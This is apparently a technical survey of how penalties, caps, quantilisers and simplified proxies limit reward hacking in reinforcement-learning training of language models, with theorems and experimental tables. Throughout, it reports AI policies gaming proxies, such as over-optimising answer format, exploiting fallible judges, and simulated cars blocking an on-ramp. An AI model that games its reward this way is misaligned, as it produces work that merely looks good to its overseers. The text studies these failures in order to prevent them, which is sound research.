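The gradient penalty still raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when fixed rules computed the reward. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to how the reward combined two parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the required format. The format matters only because the checking program has to find the answer.

The reward covered both formatting and solving the problem, and formatting is much easier. With the gradient penalty, the smaller policy solved more problems than it did without the penalty, although its formatting score was slightly lower. Without the penalty, its formatting was close to perfect, but this came at the expense of solving problems. Ackermann and colleagues describe this excessive focus on formatting as a kind of reward hacking, even though both parts of the reward were scored accurately and neither could be hacked on its own.

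They looked for a similar effect in MATH, a set of harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 46.3 per cent accuracy and reached 54.8 per cent without a penalty and 57.6 per cent with the gradient penalty. They sorted the problems into five groups by how often the starting model solved that type. The table gives accuracy after 250 and 1,000 training steps.

| Starting model's success rate | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Gradient penalty, step 250 | Gradient penalty, step 1,000 |
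|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Above 80% | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised policy improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. Only the easiest group improved, but accuracy fell most in the second-easiest group and least in the hardest. Ordinary overfitting to the training problems could also cause such a general decline. The table is good evidence that the gradient penalty kept accuracy from falling, but weaker evidence about why it fell without the penalty.

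### Moving the reference point

A fixed KL penalty constrains training more the longer it goes on, because even a good policy has to move away from where it started. Developers can loosen this constraint with reference resets. They periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which brings the penalty back to zero, and then continue training.

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If each round reaches its best policy, the first round multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ before rescaling, and the second multiplies it by the same factor again. After $t$ rounds the result is

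$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\,\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

A single round with a penalty of $\beta/t$ would give exactly the same policy. Resets do not remove any proxy error, and with enough of them the policy ends up wherever the proxy is highest.

In practice, resets can do much better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table gives the percentage of the trained models' summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summaries.

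| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no strength of fixed penalty matched the resets, so the path training took must have mattered as well as the penalty's strength. Ackermann and colleagues think that resets work as an indirect gradient penalty. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. Each new round then started in a region where the proxy was more reliable.

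The advantage did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, where the largest policy did worse with resets than with an ordinary KL penalty. The three policies won 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent of comparisons with resets, and 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent with the ordinary penalty.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation, unrelated to proxy error. It measures a policy's coverage by the average number of responses one would have to sample to get a best possible one. Basic reinforcement learning can worsen coverage even while the average reward rises.

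Suppose a model has three possible answers. The best scores 1 and has a 10 per cent probability, a decent one scores 0.9 and has 80 per cent, and a bad one scores 0 and has 10 per cent. The average score is 0.82. Basic reinforcement learning promotes each answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.018 for the best answer and 0.064 for the decent one. At first, the decent answer gains so much that the best one becomes rarer.

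In this example the best answer soon recovers. Huang and colleagues construct a case where it becomes exponentially rare, so learning stalls for an exponentially long time, even though the starting model needed at most six samples on average to find it. A KL penalty with a fixed reference does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy get close to the best average reward is also too weak to stop the best answer from becoming so rare along the way.

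Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, so each step is small but the policy can still reach the best answers. If every round reaches its best policy, the average reward after $t$ rounds falls short of the maximum by at most $\beta \log C / t$, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, 18 rounds are enough to get within 0.1 of the maximum. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for rounds that are only approximately solved.

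Their theory takes the reward as given and shows that resets help a policy reach the maximum of whatever reward it is trained on. This is good if the reward is accurate and bad if the maximum is a hack. On the summaries, the gold score also improved, so the resets did more than exploit the proxy faster. Both explanations could be partly right for the summaries.

### What developers do

Many published recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. *MiMo* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, says that removing the penalty let the policy reach its full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls this common practice and says that it allowed freer updates without leading to overoptimisation. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, says that the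 penalty was removed from reasoning training to speed up improvement.

Other developers have kept the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in the training objective but varies its strength by subject. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. This agrees with the GSM8K runs, where the penalty helped with a fallible judge but was useless or harmful with fixed rules.

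Even without the penalty, PPO and GRPO restrain the policy through clipping, which removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. Clipping does not limit the total change over many rounds, so the policy can still move far from where it started.

A KL penalty can also keep training stable. In small experiments that trained models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO with a KL penalty towards the policy that had just generated the responses. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of a task, and errors increased as training went on. Like PPO's limit on each update, a penalty towards a recent policy controls how fast the policy moves but does little to keep it near its starting point.

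A program can check answers in mathematics and programming but not in advice or creative writing, where developers have also been changing the proxy. GLM-5's developers combined fixed rules with two kinds of learned reward: conventional reward models, which they considered efficient but more open to reward hacking, and language models that write out their evaluations, which they considered harder to exploit but noisier. They also added answers written by human experts, because training only on the model's own answers tended to make its style verbose and formulaic.

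DeepSeek went further in June 2026 and stopped using conventional reward models altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations. But a policy that grades its own answers may miss the faults it made in writing them, and a KL penalty would not correct those faults.

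DeepSeek-V4 also uses KL divergence to train one model to imitate several specialists. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with GRPO settings close to those of its earlier models. In the final stage, it trained a single model to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. This term pulls the policy towards models that reinforcement learning has already changed, so the policy could inherit any reward hacking the specialists had learned.

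## What can a regulariser guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

A penalty on the policy can guarantee a minimum level of true reward if the proxy's errors fall within a set specific to that penalty. Some realistic errors fall outside the set that the KL penalty covers.

### Preparing for the worst objective in a set

Suppose a chatbot can give either of two answers, which the proxy scores at 1 and 0.9. The designer knows only that the squares of the two errors add up to at most 0.25. Always giving the first answer guarantees a true reward of just 0.5, because the whole error might fall on that answer. Giving each answer half the time guarantees about 0.60. For a policy that gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the worst possible average is

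$$\sum_i p_i\,\hat r_i \;-\; 0.5\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This is an ordinary regularised objective, the proxy reward minus a penalty for concentrating on a few answers. Adding that penalty for any reason also guards against the worst reward in the set.

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove that planning for uncertain rewards is equivalent to regularising the policy, with the set of possible rewards determining the penalty. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) start from the penalty instead. They show that for any convex penalty, the regularised policy is optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an imaginary opponent who is penalised for moving it away from the proxy.

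Nearly every regulariser is optimal against some set of errors, so it means little to call a method robust without naming the set. The designer also needs a reason to think the proxy's real errors are in that set.

For the KL penalty, one can write the condition down. Let $\Delta(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates response $y$. Then every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{what training maximises}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]}_{\text{allowance for error}}$$

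The allowance depends on the proxy's errors and the reference policy but not on the trained policy, so any increase in the training objective raises the guaranteed minimum by the same amount. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, study the set of errors that need no allowance. They also find that a stronger penalty covers more errors, contrary to what an earlier analysis suggested.

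The allowance is small for errors on rare responses, unless the errors are very large. With $\beta = 1$, if the proxy overrates only one response, which the reference policy gives once in a million tries, the allowance is 0.0001 for an error of 5 points, 0.02 for 10 points and 6.2 for 20 points. An error of the same size adds more to the allowance when the response is common. If 20 per cent of the reference policy's answers flatter the user and the proxy overrates those answers by one point, the allowance is 0.30.

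A designer can also build caution into the proxy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses. In that experiment, correcting the proxy made a KL penalty unnecessary. Policies trained on the original reward model did much better with the penalty than without it, whereas those trained on the pessimistic model did better without it.

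### When the proxy correlates with the true reward

The allowance for error is hard to calculate because it depends on the size of every error. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee using only the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. They argue that designers choose proxies roughly by imagining typical behaviour and picking a measure that tracks what they want in that setting. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But in a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked a motorway on-ramp, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramp stuck.

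Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking when it earns less true reward than the reference policy. To rule this out, they penalise the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

which is zero when the policies are identical. It is 2 for a policy that triples the probability of a third of the responses and drops the rest.

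Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a sharper version of the bound. Both rewards are in standard units, with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. If a policy raises the average proxy reward by $m$, its gain in true reward is at least

$$r\,m \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

We can prove the bound by writing the true reward as $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part contributes $r\,m$ to the gain. The remainder's mean changes by its covariance with the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference policy. That ratio has variance $\chi^2$, of which the proxy accounts for $m^2$. In the worst case, the rest of the ratio's variation is perfectly negatively correlated with the remainder and lowers its mean by $\sqrt{\chi^2 -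 m^2}$. Some true reward attains this worst case, so no one can prove a better bound from $r$, $m$ and $\chi^2$ alone.

With $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the sharper bound guarantees a gain of 0.2 when $r = 0.8$. When $r = 0.5$ the bound is about −0.37, so the policy might do worse than the reference. The original bound gives 0.19 and −0.45 for the same two cases. Both bounds are positive exactly when $m^2 > (1-r^2)\,\chi^2$. The sharper bound therefore guarantees a larger gain, but only for policies that the original bound already showed to be safe.

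The guarantee is easiest to see for a policy that samples from the reference policy and keeps only the responses with the highest proxy scores. The table assumes that proxy scores are normally distributed. Its fourth column shows the gain in true reward under the further assumption that the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal.

| Share of responses kept | Proxy gain $m$ | $\chi^2$ | True gain if all is normal, $r = 0.8$ | Guaranteed gain, $r = 0.8$ | Correlation needed for a positive guarantee |
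|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Top third | 1.09 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Top tenth | 1.76 | 9 | 1.40 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | 2.13 | −3.62 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true reward guarantees some gain in true reward if the policy keeps the top-scoring third of responses, but not if it keeps only the top tenth. If the two were jointly normal, the true reward would keep rising as selection tightened. But the correlation could also be 0.8 when most of the top-scoring hundredth are hacks, because so few responses hardly affect a correlation across all of them.

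The bound also requires that the reference policy have some chance of doing whatever the policy does. Human drivers practically never stop permanently on an on-ramp, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether average speed is still a good proxy when cars do. A language model used as the reference policy gives every string some probability, so it always meets the condition formally. But when the policy produces strings that are rare enough under the reference policy, $\chi^2$ becomes so large that the bound is useless.

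### Why chi-squared, and why whole trajectories

KL divergence penalises a policy much less than $\chi^2$ does for making rare responses common. If a policy raises a one-in-a-million response to 1 per cent and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but $\chi^2$ is 100. This is because the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself.

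For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend changing what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy receives only a small penalty, although the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action, known as its occupancy measure. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response.

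They tested the penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political downsides of lockdowns. In the glucose simulator, the proxy favours cheap treatment over the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The language-model test uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

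| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | $\chi^2$, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
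| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions | 16.94 | Not run |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference. The $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy prevented this in all five environments. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11 per cent. The pandemic proxy omits political cost entirely, and a penalty on the policy cannot add it.

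For language models, the advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL was 0.13, smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results also somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that earned the most true reward, and a designer normally could not measure true reward.

### Training against the worst case directly

Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximise its reward under the worst objective that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. The sharper bound gives a formula for this worst case, so they do not need to train an adversarial network to find it.

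Both this method and the earlier one estimate how much more often the trained policy reaches a situation than the reference policy does, using a network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that this network had received too few updates in the earlier experiments, so policies still reached situations that the reference policy never did, where the guarantee does not hold. More updates reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance, even without the new objective.

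Policies trained with the new objective did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case improvement is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues trained the policies on the same quantity they then measured. Their worst-case scores also leave out any behaviour that the reference policy never shows. In a fairer test, they fixed the trained policies and drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation, using features of the real objective. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the new method had a higher average and less variation than the earlier one at most levels.

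They also tried narrowing the set of possible objectives by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Without this assumption, training may prepare the policy for absurd objectives that nobody holds. The assumption also lets a designer see which feature weights would do the most damage. But the narrower set lost its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

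### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

The policies in the table of kept shares are quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as what people usually do. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

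$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c]$$

A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If actions drawn from that distribution cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantiliser's actions do so at most once in 10,000. This holds however wrongly the proxy scores the disaster, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions cause it. Among all policies that satisfy the same limit on every action, the quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score.

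A KL limit gives much weaker protection. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the trusted distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could take a one-in-a-million action 38 per cent of the time.

But the protection depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people already cause the harm once in 50 actions, a limit of 100 times that rate is above 100% and rules nothing out. The factor also compounds over a sequence of decisions. A system that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. To keep the original guarantee, the system would have to rank and sample whole plans instead.

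A limit on harm does not guarantee a benefit either, because the quantiliser may choose actions that score well only because of errors in the proxy, and these could be no better than average.

### Heavy-tailed error

The allowance for error in the KL guarantee contains an average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential, so this average is infinite and the guarantee fails for every penalty strength $\beta$.

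Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this failure can actually occur and isn't just a weakness of the inequality. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true reward approaches that of the reference policy.

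Suppose that the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-2}$ for every $t$ above 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of $10^{-12}$. A policy that raises this probability to $10^{-5}$ increases the average proxy reward by at least about 10, since one response in 100,000 now scores over a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Choosing a more extreme threshold makes it cheaper still:

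| Errors above | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-2}$ | At least about 10 | 0.08 |
| One million | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-5}$ | At least about 10 | 0.00015 |
| One billion | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-8}$ | At least about 10 | 0.0000002 |

If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 would cost at least 50 nats.

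"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means losing all the benefit of optimisation, not causing a disaster. In the example, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times in 100,000. Its score on the training objective looks excellent, but users would notice almost no difference between the two policies.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that, depending on how training proceeds, the policy may instead move far from the reference and improve. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once most of the proxy reward comes from hacking, a policy held to that target can gain more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

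### Stricter penalties and lighter tails

A $\chi^2$ penalty can limit some errors that a KL penalty can't. If the errors have standard deviation $s$ under the reference policy, optimisation can raise their average by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, whatever the shape of the tail. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which makes the variance finite. Raising the probability of errors above a million to $10^{-5}$ still adds only 0.0003 nats of KL divergence, but $\chi^2$ rises to 100 million. With the $t^{-2}$ tail the variance is infinite, so the $\chi^2$ bound fails too.

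KL and $\chi^2$ both belong to the family of Rényi divergences,

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes KL divergence. At $\alpha = 2$ it is $\log(1 + \chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantiliser limits. A higher $\alpha$ restricts rare responses more severely.

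In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for an intermediate class of errors. The probability that these errors exceed $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$. When $\theta$ is below 1, the errors are heavy-tailed and a KL limit can fail. The theorem doesn't cover power laws such as $t^{-2}$, which have heavier tails. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did.

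Zhang and colleagues also show that the average reward under best-of-$n$ sampling can grow no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 doubles $\log n$, which multiplies the bound by about 1.4 for normal-like tails ($\theta = 2$) and by 4 for heavier tails with $\theta = \tfrac12$. The same search therefore allows more extreme proxy scores when the tail is heavier.

Kwa and colleagues prove a guarantee for proxies whose errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as designers weaken the KL penalty. Large proxy errors are then so rare that a high proxy score always remains some evidence of a good response.

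To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but was extremely improbable. Using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

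These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, since a heavy-tailed error would usually make the score heavy-tailed. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and the models are old and small by current standards.

Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured in their gold-model experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline occurred because the errors were not independent. Responses with large proxy errors may have features that people actively dislike, such as empty repetition.

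They show how much independence matters with an example in which the true value is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact when the true value is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has normal error with variance 4 inside it. The proxy is right on average at every true value, and no error is heavy-tailed. But nearly all the highest scores come from options inside that range with large positive errors, because very high true values are rarer than errors large enough to produce the same scores. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options therefore approaches a limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1, because options near the top of the range need the least error to reach a high score.

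### When more optimisation is useless or harmful

A designer also needs to know what happens to the true objective as selection on the proxy gets stricter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, works this out for several combinations of goal and error. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when further optimisation is harmful.

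Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the average goal among the selected options increases to 0.90 and then stays there. This is the weak form, in which stricter selection beyond that point neither helps nor does damage.

If the error follows a power law instead, the average goal rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. To reach a threshold of 100, an option with a perfect goal needs an error of at least 99, and a worthless one needs an error of at least 100. Under the exponential distribution, an error above 99 is 22,000 times as likely as one above 100. Under a power law whose tail falls like $t^{-2.5}$, it is only 2.5 per cent more likely, so a high score is almost no evidence that an option is good.

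| True goal | Proxy error | Effect of ever stricter selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law with a heavier tail than the error | Power law | Keeps rising, and the proxy becomes more accurate |
| Never positive | Power law with a heavier tail where the goal is worse | Falls without limit |

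The first four rows assume that error and goal are independent. The last row drops this assumption. Its proxy is right on average at every value of the goal, and its errors always have the same variance, but the thickness of the error distribution's tail changes with the goal. That change is enough to make the selected options arbitrarily bad.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a "benign" form for cases like the first row, where the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options fades to zero but the goal keeps rising. A designer who monitored only that correlation might stop optimising too early.

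They also show that a lighter tail is not always safer. In one of their examples, large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero, and a large error is stronger evidence of this when the tail is lighter. The average goal among the selected options shrinks roughly like $m^{-(b-1)}$ as the threshold $m$ rises, where a larger $b$ means a lighter error tail. With the error's scale set to 1 and a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 for $b = 3$ and about 0.001 for $b = 4$.

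In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude that designers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance which form of Goodhart's law they face. The error is the difference between the proxy and a goal that nobody can write down, so the tail of the error is unknown. The authors regard the strong form as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation.

The point about ignorance is sound, because testing the proxy's own scores, as Kwa and colleagues did, gives only indirect evidence about the error. The claim about the default is weaker, because it assumes that errors are likely to have heavier tails than the goal. Maier and colleagues offer a general argument for this assumption but no measurements. The theorems also describe the limit of unbounded selection, and a real training run may stop long before that limit.

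### Capping the reward

Capping the reward of each response is a simple remedy for heavy-tailed error. In the example with the $t^{-2}$ tail, the policy gained 10 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the designer treats every score above 100 as 100, a policy with the same KL divergence can gain at most 0.9 points. To gain 10, it would have to give top-scoring responses about a tenth of the time, which requires a KL divergence of roughly 0.6 nats.

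The cap has to apply to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that averaging the raw rewards first, then passing the average through a function with an upper limit, makes things worse. A few extreme hacks are enough to bring the average close to the limit, after which the policy can gain almost nothing from better responses and does best by staying near the reference policy.

Capping is an old practice in reinforcement learning. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip every change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues cite this as evidence that a designer can sometimes reshape a reward without bad effects, especially when the original reward wasn't quite the real goal.

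Capping rewards does harm when the true stakes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, since financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed. Suppose a trade earns 1 99 per cent of the time and loses 1,000 the rest of the time. Its average return is −9.01. If rewards are capped between −1 and 1, the average becomes +0.98, and the system learns to make the trade as often as it can.

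Capping only the high rewards would keep the average at −9.01 and still stop a policy from gaining from huge overestimates. But the system could then no longer distinguish a good outcome from a spectacular one. A research assistant trained this way would have no reason to prefer a long shot at a major discovery to a safe, minor result.

Capping the proxy reward does not change which responses score highest. In Ackermann and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the judge could not give a grade above 5, and policies still learned to exploit it.

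## What if the simpler proxy is the wrong one?

Simplifying a proxy is supposed to improve it, whereas penalties, caps and quantilisers only limit the damage a bad proxy can do. Simplification can fail because the simpler proxy leaves out something people value, or because the data favour a rule that is simple but wrong.

### Omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the effect of leaving things a person values out of a proxy. The person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of them. The robot increases the proxy step by step. Resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

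One of their examples is a content recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16, and none of the four can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

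The floor at zero limits this loss. Suppose instead that well-being has no floor, and that a designer values revenue $R$ and well-being $W$ at $4\sqrt{R} + W$. If the two can add up to at most 10, the value peaks at 14, when $R = 4$ and $W = 6$. At $R = 100$, well-being is −90 and the value is −50. A system that maximises revenue will keep increasing $R$ beyond that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. First, changes to the world in any direction must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough. (Formally, for every level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when each further increase in an attribute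 adds less value relative to the resources it requires.

This result holds regardless of which attributes the designer included or how accurately the proxy weights them. A very large ridge penalty nearly creates such an omission, as it did with invented quotations.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to stop the robot from changing anything that isn't included in the proxy. Improving a suitable proxy then produces real gains. But the designer would have to protect a large number of attributes without knowing what they all are.

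Another remedy is to replace the proxy regularly. Each new proxy covers the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the recommender example, the designer would switch to diversity and well-being once revenue and engagement had passed 5. Regular replacement guarantees progress only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the updates. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

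Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, and each successive proxy needs to include only two attributes. So in this model a very simple proxy can be good enough, provided that it is temporary and the robot leaves the other attributes unchanged.

### Simplifications that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can simplify a reward function with no risk at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is a simplification if, for every pair of policies under consideration,

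$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \;\Rightarrow\; J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi'), \qquad J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi') \;\Rightarrow\; J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi')$$

and it treats at least one pair of unequal policies as equal. A simplification may ignore a difference, but it may not reverse one or invent one.

Even avoiding reversals is harder than it looks. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that gives points only for the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

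Rounding the values can also cause a reversal. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each room 1 causes no reversal. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

When policies can act at random, no useful simplification is safe. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and proxy values of 0, 1 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 1.5 in true value but 0.5 in proxy value, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

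Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Across all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy that never reverses the true ranking must either match it exactly or give every policy the same score. This still holds if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The result applies to language models because they sample their responses at random.

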